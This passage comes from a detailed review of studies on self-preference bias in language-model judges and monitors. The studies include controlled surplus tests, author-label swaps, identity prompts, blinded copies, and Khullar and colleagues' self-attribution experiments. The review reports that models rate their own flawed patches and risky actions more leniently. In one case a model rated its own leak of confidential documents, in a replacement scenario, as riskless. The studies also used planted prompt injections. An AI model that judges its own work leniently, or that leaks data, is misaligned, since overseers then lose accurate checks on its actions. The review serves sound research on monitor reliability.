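Larger models account for much of what is left. On the general requests, the surplus after the control was −0.2 points for the smallest Qwen model (0.5B), 4.9 for 7B, 9.2 for 14B and 11.9 for 32B. Without the control, the smallest model would seem the most biased, because it picked its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the 32B model, but guessing would produce almost exactly the same rate as the smallest model's. On factual questions, the surplus grew at every step in size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B.

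Gemma 2 27B is an exception to the trend on factual questions, with a surplus of only 0.9 points. Some of the larger surpluses come from very small samples, because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point surplus on maths, for example, is based on 20 wrong answers.

The control assumes that the third model's answer is as hard for the judge to reject as its own, which may not be true. A judge that mistakes B for the right answer will accept its own B more readily than another model's C, and this would produce a surplus even without favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only third-model answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge, so only the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over maths, facts and code, a surplus of about 13 points remained for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight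 models it was zero or negative.

These three models preferred their own version of a mistake to another model's version of the same mistake. This is probably the study's best evidence that some judges really favour their own text. Either recognition of their own text or a preference for predictable wording could explain it.

The substitute answers could also be too good. For GPT-4's news summaries, the third models were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4. Their summaries that lost to the rival may still have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries, and a fair judge would then have picked them more often. The −22.8 points therefore don't show that GPT-4 is prejudiced against itself, but they weaken the case that its votes in the 2024 summary experiment reflected favouritism, because GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries only about half the time.

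Across all tasks, the judges and their substitutes were fairly well matched, with a correlation of 0.85 between their win rates against the same rivals. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference to the results.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how unsure the judges were by how close their votes came to 50:50. Judges that were unsure when their own wrong answer was in the pair tended to be equally unsure when another model's was (again a correlation of 0.85). The researchers take this as a further sign that much of the reported bias is uncertainty. The result fits that explanation but adds little support for it, since a judge could be equally unsure in both cases and still lean towards its own answer in one.

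### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps the judge

Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence for this inconsistent and say self-preference seemed to rise for Qwen models and on factual questions.

Their figures are somewhat more favourable to reasoning than that. They tested five models on three tasks, and the surplus was lower with reasoning than without it in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on factual questions. On factual questions, the rate before adjusting for the control rose for four of the five models. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers slightly more often when it reasoned (68.2%, up from 65.4%), but its surplus fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 because it became more likely to accept wrong answers in general.

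The clearest exception is maths, where Qwen2.5-14B's surplus rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.4 to 18.9. The samples with and without reasoning differ greatly in size (28 wrong answers against 122 for Qwen2.5-14B), so none of these changes is measured precisely. Reasoning may well reduce favouritism in many cases, but 7 of the 15 surpluses were still significantly above zero.

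### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, many of them newer, and still found bias in most. Their method avoids wrong answers by comparing only answers of equal quality. Each model answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then counted how often a judge picked its own answer over an equally good one both when its own was shown first and when it was shown second.

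For comparison, the researchers took pairs of equal answers by two other models, called one of the two the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target in both orders. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
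| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three were close to neutral.

The researchers also tested whether more capable models are fairer. They gave each judge 100 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, by at least 2.5 points. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose correctly in 87 pairs, the best result of all 20 models, and was also the most biased towards itself. DeepSeek-V3-0324 got 82 right and was nearly neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84 right and was the most biased against itself. Bias also had no clear relationship to the quality of a model's own answers. The data support the conclusion that capability doesn't remove bias, but not the stronger claim in Yang and colleagues' introduction that stronger models often have more of it.

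The negative bias scores of two reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-0528, probably mean very little. The models scored 51 and 55 on the clear-cut pairs, little better than guessing, and picked their own answers in both orders less than 1% of the time. The test required a single-letter reply, which may not have suited them.

This control is not comparable to Roytburg and colleagues'. The second rate corrects for how decisive a judge is, because a judge whose choice changes whenever the answers are reordered will score low on both rates. But since the target is an arbitrary choice between two other models' answers, the rate can't correct for the kind of answer a judge prefers. A judge that favours long answers with many headings, and writes that way itself, would pick its own answer more often than an arbitrary target even if authorship played no part in its choice. The researchers'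 claim that the subtraction removes such preferences seems too strong.

The retest doesn't rule out gaps in knowledge as a reason why judges prefer their own answers. Suppose a judge's answer contains a factual error but is otherwise excellent, while the rival's is accurate but dull, and both score 8. If the judge doesn't notice the error, it will prefer its own answer because that answer seems better. Answers also count as equal in quality based on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rank correlation of 0.66. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with human experts 80% of the time about which answers were equally good.

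Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves. They had the judge choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer chosen on most of them won. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average, but more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

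### Grading against a checklist

The other recent study, by Pombal and colleagues, is closer to what a code reviewer does. It used rubric-based grading, in which a judge reads one piece of work and decides whether it satisfies each item on a checklist (the rubric). A program could verify every item, some of which were instructions such as "no commas" and others tests that a piece of code had to pass.

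They counted how often a judge passed items that the work had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for models from other families. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 10% of the other models' failures, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, by far the highest of the 12 judges. The open model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, meaning it judged itself slightly more harshly than others, though that difference could be chance. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

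GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It must have rarely passed other models' failures, so even with a ratio of 20 it may have passed only a minority of its own. Still, a developer who measured GPT-5's accuracy on other models' code would badly overestimate how well it catches its own bugs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on the instruction checklists rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 with high reasoning effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise even when both error rates fall, if the judge improves more on other models' work than on its own, so this is not necessarily a reason to turn reasoning off.

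The researchers also used checklists written by people for medical conversations, where many items are matters of opinion. They treated the majority vote of five models from different families as the right answer. GPT-5 favoured itself over the other models by about 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the order of closely ranked models. Both Llama models were stricter with themselves than with the others.

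The difficulty of the models' mistakes explains part of the effect for both GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, but clearly not all of GPT-5's ratio of 20. A strong programmer's bugs are subtler than a weak one's, so any judge would miss more of them. To test this explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped the pieces of code by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, but zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, the effect nearly vanished among the hardest code (a ratio of 1.1) but not in the easier groups.

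The researchers also tested whether judges recognised their own work by asking the nine open models whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the outputs they correctly claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. Predictability explained less of the bias, as the ratio was still 1.48 when the researchers compared only the outputs each judge found most predictable. This suggests that recognition explains the bias better than familiarity does, unless the judges were claiming work because they thought it was good, as models tend to do.

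Sorting by difficulty is a weaker control than swapping in another model's wrong answer, because it measures how hard the code was for judges in general. GPT-5's own bugs may be especially hard for it to spot. If it misread the problem when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when checking. In a further test, closer to Roytburg and colleagues' control, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one model of similar ability at a time, using only checklist items that both had failed. Self-preference shrank in some of these comparisons but never disappeared.

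Two programs can still fail the same test because of different mistakes, and GPT-5 might overlook only the mistake it would make itself. Ruling that out would require pairs of programs with the same bug, much as Roytburg and colleagues matched answers with the same wrong conclusion.

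## Changing only the author label

Researchers can isolate the effect of an author label by showing a judge the same work more than once and changing only the stated author.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Songeun Chae and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by changing only the author label. They also kept style out of the comparison by having the models judge material that contained none of the models' own prose.

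### Judging choices instead of prose

The researchers used a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, but no story was written. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections across all models. Because every selection came from the same 200 sentences, the wording could not reveal which model had made it.

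The choices could still reveal which model made them, because different models favored different options. A simple program that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling). In the blind test, each model scored all 300 selections three times without being told who had made them, for a total of 9,000 runs.

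Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, with an average of 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the others. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections lower, by 0.67 and 0.90. The other five gaps were not statistically significant.

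However, nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. To separate favouritism from quality, Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. In plain words, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + judge's generosity + quality of the selector's choices + quality of this selection + bonus if the judge made it

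Suppose the overall average score is 4.5, and one judge scores everything 0.5 lower than its peers do. Its own selections are good, and typically score 0.8 above average with every judge. A fair score for them from this judge would be 4.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 4.8. If it gives them 4.9, the bonus is only 0.1, even though its raw scores for its own selections are about a full point higher than for the others.

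With all ten judges included, the estimated bonus was 0.18 points. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. In every category, at least 81% of their scores fell on two adjacent numbers. Without them, the bonus was 0.003, effectively zero. The only remaining effect was on originality, where judges were slightly stricter with themselves.

Llama and Mistral score everything alike but appear to favour their own selections, probably because the other judges scored those selections low. The statistical model would then predict low scores from Llama and Mistral too, and would count their usual high marks as favouritism.

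Because the result depends on dropping two of the ten judges, the researchers also analysed all ten, allowing the size of the bonus to differ between judges. The average bonus was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The bonus varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some may well favour themselves while others do the opposite.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence that familiarity does not cause self-preference, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This evidence is fairly weak. The sentences were the same for everyone and appeared in random order, so a judge's own list may not have been any easier for it to predict.

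### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled test, the researchers used the blind scores to build 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, with blind averages within 0.25 points of each other and scores in each category at most one point apart. The judge then scored every selection three times labelled as "your own selection" and three times labelled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. With ten judges, this made 4,800 runs.

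Selections the judge had actually made averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "other" label. For selections by another model, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48. Changing the label from "other" to "own" raised scores by about 0.43 points, while the real author made almost no difference. Scores for originality and dimensionality shifted most, by more than half a point each, and coherence shifted least, by 0.29.

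A gap of 0.43 could mean that judges are generous to themselves, harsh to others, or both. The blind scores help here because they show what each judge gave the same selections with no label:

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
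| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges, including Gemini, raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude and DeepSeek raised scores for "own" work but did not reliably change scores for "other" work. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work, and Llama lowered scores under both labels. Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label removed about 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for roughly two thirds of the gap.

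That split is less certain than the gap itself, because the labelled prompts also differed from the blind ones in small ways that could have changed scores under both labels. For example, they included a mention that the selection was for a fictional narrative.

Creative choices have no correct answer, which limits what the experiment can say about audits. A developer might be tempted to tell a judge that its own transcript came from another model, in the hope of a stricter review. In this experiment that would have lowered the scores, but nobody can say whether the lower scores were more accurate. The researchers did not check their scoring categories against human judgements either, and they say it's unclear whether the effect extends to tasks with verifiable answers, such as reasoning. (Anthropic's label test on agent transcripts, described later, is closer to a real audit.)

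They repeated the labelled test on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, another model rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, which is about a third of the effect on story selections, relative to the length of the scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, possibly because judges that rate an idea as more novel also rate it as harder to carry out.

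### Labels that name a model

Chae and colleagues avoided model names because models have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write ten blog posts each and vote for the best post on each topic. Without labels, each model chose its own post in 45% to 50% of votes. With true labels, Claude's rate rose to 60% while Gemini's fell to 11%.

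The "Claude" label helped a post and the "Gemini" label hurt it, regardless of which model wrote it. When Claude's posts were labeled "Gemini", Claude chose them only 18% of the time. Claude's apparent bias toward its own posts and Gemini's apparent bias against its own could therefore both come from associating Claude with better writing. The experiment used only 30 posts, so the percentages are rough.

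*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested newer models on four documents Popov had written without AI. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed between versions, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each model scored each version 152 times.

Labelling a text with the judge's own name instead of a rival's did not consistently raise its score. The average change was −0.10 for Claude, −0.04 for GPT and +0.05 for Gemini. But Claude's average combines large effects in opposite directions. Its own name lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 and raised the score of an exam answer by 0.75.

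Even the effect on the exam answer was inconsistent. In the main experiment, adding "Claude" to a plain filename raised the answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov ran the test through different software, the label made no difference if the answer was pasted in as text, and lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 if it was uploaded as a file. Four documents are too few to show what causes these differences. A follow-up with 90 texts written by language models found some self-preference, and the label's effect again varied from text to text.

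### Giving a model a different identity

A name works as an "own" label only if the judge knows the name is its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that some models did not know their own names unless a developer told them, so researchers could give them a false identity.

The main test was a word-association task borrowed from psychology. The model got a list of pleasant words such as "love" and "peace" and unpleasant ones such as "hate" and "war", and had to write one of two names, say GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score is the share of words assigned in the model's favour, so 0.5 means no preference.

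On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude. Through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On the website, these reportedly begin with a line telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The API version had no such line. Asked "Which version of Claude are you?", it replied that it was Claude 2.0. (That question invites the mistake, so it probably overstates the confusion.)

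The researchers then added one line to the system prompt that identified the model either correctly or as a rival. They ran each combination 240 times.

| Model and comparison | Score with true identity | Score with rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, GPT against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
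| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

When GPT-4o was told it was Gemini, it gave almost every pleasant word to Gemini. The preference shifted towards the assigned identity in all four comparisons, reversing in three and disappearing in one. It also followed an invented identity, "Kingo", which can't have had a reputation in the training data. Mentioning a model's name was not enough to create a preference for it, since the line "You are not ChatGPT" often pushed preferences towards the other model.

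Word associations are very different from an audit, so the researchers also asked the models to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Each description favoured one model over another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity, though most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point.

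Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced the bias. The chance that a model's ratings favoured the option linked to its assigned identity fell only from 65.6% to 64.9%. This doesn't seem decisive, since a model could follow the instruction to be ChatGPT more readily than the instruction to be neutral. The distinction may not matter much for an audit, because the score is biased either way. A bigger limitation is that no model judged anything it had written. The experiment shows that favouritism can follow the identity a model is told it has, without depending on the model's actual weights.

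### Coding agents and their own company's code

The software around a coding agent usually supplies it with an identity. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers randomly attributed the code to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody, and ran the test five times.

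Changing only the author label revealed no meaningful favouritism. Claude graded code labelled "Claude" and code labelled "Codex" about equally. Codex slightly preferred code labelled "Codex" to code labelled "Claude", and both agents gave slightly higher grades to code they believed a person had written.

The same agents favored their own developers' models in other tasks. When they wrote programs that needed an AI model, Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When they designed systems for judging other models, both nearly always chose their own model as the judge when free to choose.

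For Claude, much of this came from the surrounding software. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 appointed itself 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. It did so 7% of the time through the API, without Claude Code's instructions.

The result on code is compatible with the KAIST experiment. The label "Claude" could refer to any Claude model, while "your own selection" clearly refers to the judge's own choice. Code also gives a judge something definite to check, so the label may matter less. The result is mildly reassuring for code review, but with only 25 snippets and two agents, the test could easily have missed a small bias.

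### Asking a blinded copy

A developer can't rely on a judge's written explanation to reveal that a label influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. A developer could instead tell the judge to ignore who wrote the work.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of instruction with race and gender rather than authorship. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Some versions of each case gave the person's race and gender, and one version left them out. A model that could ignore this information would give the same answer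 to every version of a case.

The researchers compared the odds of "yes" against "no" on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These are the average distances from the model's blind answer:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

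For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 4, and 5.46 means a factor of more than 200. A large change need not reverse the answer, since it can also make a nearly certain answer more certain. The instructions reduced some of the systematic differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the answers the model would have given without the information.

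The instruction fails because it requires the model to predict its own answer in a situation it isn't in. The information is still in its context, so the model has to guess how much that information is affecting its answer and correct by the right amount. People who know how something turned out also misjudge what they would have expected beforehand. Even when the models were given a version of the case without race and gender and told to imagine they had never seen the original, their answers were further from the blind ones than with no instruction.

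Unlike a person, a language model can send a question to a second copy of itself that has never seen the information it is supposed to ignore. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for doing this. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%, and they sometimes left clues such as "he" or "she" in the question. The researchers therefore also supplied answers from a properly blinded copy, which both models mostly adopted. This brought the models closer to their blind answers than they had been with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

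The models did not always defer to the copy. In a separate test, they judged disputes between the user and someone else after seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as knowing flattery. It could also be the original bias persisting in a weaker form.

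For an audit, it would be safer to make the blinded copy's verdict final than to pass it back to a model that knows the author. Deleting the label is easy when it is a line at the top of the prompt, but hiding the author is harder when an agent's name appears throughout its transcript, or when the work is in the judge's own earlier turn and the conversation implies who wrote it.

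## Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

Chat software marks each message as the user's or the model's, so anything in the model's turn looks like the model's own work, even if no one states who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn than when a user showed them the same action. They call this self-attribution bias.

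### Three ways to ask for the same rating

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a patch that deletes log files more than 30 days old, and the agent writes one that deletes every file in the folder. There are three ways to ask the agent's model to rate it:

| Layout | Where the patch is | What the user writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | "Someone has proposed this patch for deleting old logs. How correct is it, from 1 to 10?" |
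| Same turn | In the same response as the rating | "Write a patch that deletes old logs, then say how correct it is, from 1 to 10." |
| Previous turn | In the model's last message | "How correct is that patch, from 1 to 10?" |

A judge that considered only the patch would give it the same low score in all three layouts, say 2, while one with self-attribution bias might give it 2 in the fresh context and 6 in the other two.

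To compare layouts fairly, the researchers had to keep the patch the same. They saved the patches that models wrote and reused them. For the previous-turn layout, they inserted the saved patch into the conversation as the model's last message, which is known as prefilling. They could then calculate for each patch:

shift = score in the model's own turn − score in a fresh context

A shift is lenient if it raises a correctness score or lowers a risk score. The judge and the patch are the same in both terms, so the patch's quality and style can't explain the shift. Shared errors can't explain it either, because a judge that lacks the knowledge to spot a bug lacks it in every layout.

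The researchers also varied who had written the patch. In the coding tests, the large shifts mostly appeared when the judge had written the patch and the patch was in the judge's own turn. A more critical-sounding prompt in the fresh context would not alone explain this pattern, because patches by any author would then score higher in the judge's own turn. The pattern also doesn't fit a general preference for one's own work, since judges would then favour their patches in a fresh context too.

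### The tasks and the models

The two coding tasks used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that show whether a patch works. In one task, models rated how correct their patches were. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

In the other, models rated security risk. The researchers planted instructions to use unsafe practices, such as running system commands insecurely, in code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions, then had it rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.

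Two further tasks involved agents using email and other software. In one, an assistant handling a company's email faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The other used 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In these, the judge never chose the action it rated. Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas from Reddit.

The results cover ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The methods section also lists an eleventh, GPT-4o. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

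### How far the ratings moved

The AUROC figures for code correctness given earlier mean that the judge ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh context (0.99), 8% in the previous turn (0.92) and 11% in the same turn (0.89). An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that can't run the tests, so the failing patches may have been fairly easy to spot.

In one of the security settings, judges were five times as likely to wrongly approve a patch containing a planted vulnerability when the patch appeared in their own turn. But the sample included only cases in which the model had already followed the planted instruction when writing the patch, and so had failed to notice or resist the problem. The fivefold increase may not apply to insecure code in general.

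The most extreme shifts came from the email scenario. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Some imbalance is to be expected, since an action this risky rarely scores 0 in a fresh context, but random variation seems unlikely to turn a 10 into a 0 very often.

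An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives averages for 65 high-risk situations, such as clicking a phishing link. Models rated the risk at 82 out of 100 before the action, about 20 points lower when the action was in their previous turn, and about 16 points lower when it was in the same turn. On open-ended factual questions, models raised the score of their own answer in 34% of cases, lowered it in 16% and left it unchanged in half.

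These computer-use averages probably overstate the bias somewhat, because Khullar and colleagues excluded cases where a model substituted a safer action or refused to accept that it had taken the harmful one. A model that disowns an action would presumably not have rated it leniently.

### Why leniency towards bad work does more damage

These judges raised their scores mainly for failing patches, so a developer can't correct the scores by changing the pass mark. If a monitor added the same amount to every score, the developer could simply raise the pass mark by that amount.

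For example, suppose a judge in a fresh context gives three working patches 9, 8 and 8, and three failing ones 5, 4 and 2. A pass mark of 6 separates the two groups. If every score rises by one point, a pass mark of 7 still separates them. But suppose instead that the working patches keep their original scores and the failing ones get 9, 7 and 2. A pass mark of 6 then lets two failing patches through. Raising it to 9 blocks two working patches and still lets one failing patch through.

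Part of the unevenness may come from the scale's upper limit of 10. A working patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point, while a failing patch that scores 3 can gain seven. This would help explain the bias but wouldn't make it less harmful, because a monitor is meant to catch failing patches.

### Why tests on other models' work can miss the bias

Developers can label a fixed test set once and reuse it for every monitor. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can make the previous-turn and same-turn layouts look as good as a fresh context. They report an off-policy AUROC of 0.99 for both layouts, well above the on-policy figures. A developer who used the off-policy figures to choose a layout or a pass mark would let through more bad patches than expected.

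The paper is inconsistent about which models produced these figures. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and judged it in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged it in the off-policy condition. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge in both. If the caption is right, the two conditions differ in the judge model as well as in whether the judge was rating its own code, so Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be less prone to the bias. This doesn't affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 between layouts, which involves only on-policy ratings.

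Better evidence comes from a grid in which the models judged one another's patches. The shifts in both correctness and harmfulness ratings were largest when a model judged its own patches. But according to an appendix, the researchers told the judge in the cross-model runs that a different model had written the output. If they did, either the different author or the statement could have reduced the bias. A developer's fixed test set usually includes no such statement, so the bias might be easier to detect there than the grid suggests.

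The prepared computer-use situations are an exception, because the judge's risk ratings still fell substantially even though it had not chosen the action. A click on a link has little style, so a model may have few clues that the click wasn't its own, whereas a patch of several dozen lines offers many.

The results for essays on ethical dilemmas are harder to interpret. Models more often became lenient than harsh when an essay seemed to be their own, according to the paper, but its ranking labels seven of the ten models as self-critical. The labels may be reversed, because a lower harmfulness score is more lenient.

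### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

In a fresh context, the judge gave an insecure patch similar scores whether it was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average scores were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. This is roughly consistent with the KAIST experiment on author labels, in which changing the label moved scores by 0.43 on a seven-point scale. A label has some effect, but putting the patch in the judge's own turn had a much larger effect in the patch test.

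Deleting phrases such as "your patch" from a follow-up question probably won't help much, because the patch's position in the conversation already implies who wrote it.

Khullar and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the security task with different limits on its hidden reasoning, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias was sometimes weaker after longer reasoning. The researchers suggest this may be because they removed the original reasoning before asking for the rating, which made the conversation look less like one the model had produced. The test covers one model and one task, so it shows only that more reasoning is not a dependable remedy.

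### Commitment, recognition or repetition

Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend a decision because they made it. On this view, writing the patch commits the model to it, and that commitment distorts the later rating. The experiment doesn't show this directly, and several other explanations are possible.

Repetition is one possible explanation. If the judge reads the patch both when the model writes it and when the user asks for a rating, that alone might make it seem more plausible. But the published prompts for code correctness include the patch only once in the previous-turn layout. Repetition would also raise ratings for another model's patches in the same position, and those ratings rose little.

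The rest of the conversation could also cause the bias. A follow-up question comes after the original request and whatever led up to the patch, and this context might make the patch seem sensible to the judge. The model's reasoning can't be essential, though, since the bias remained when the researchers removed that reasoning.

The best support for commitment comes from a simpler experiment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London asked the open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it change its answer, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the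 first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice contained no recommendation, the model never changed its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying its first answer. They gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time when that was visible, so it was still using the question. In another test, they told the model that the first answer to the city question came from a different model. The bias disappeared, with the model changing the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

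This fits the idea that a model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own. The model may also be taking a reasonable inference too far, by treating its earlier answer as evidence that it had good reasons, even if those reasons are no longer in the context. That would be a mistake for the city questions, because the model's initial confidence already reflected all the information it had, but it isn't clearly a mistake for a patch whose reasoning the developer has deleted.

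Commitment doesn't explain how a model could tell its own patch from another model's patch in the same position, which seems to require some form of recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a possible basis for this recognition in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when the probability is spread over many. Five open chat models each had lower entropy while reading their own answers than while reading any other model's answers to the same questions.

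For Llama 3.1 70B, which Asvin G. and Lindsey studied most closely, entropy was also lower when text was in the model's turn instead of the user's, and lowest when the model had also written that text. The version without chat training showed hardly any of this. The pattern resembles the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, which was also strongest when the judge's own work was in its own turn. But Asvin G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to rate anything, and more confident predictions don't necessarily lead to more lenient ratings.

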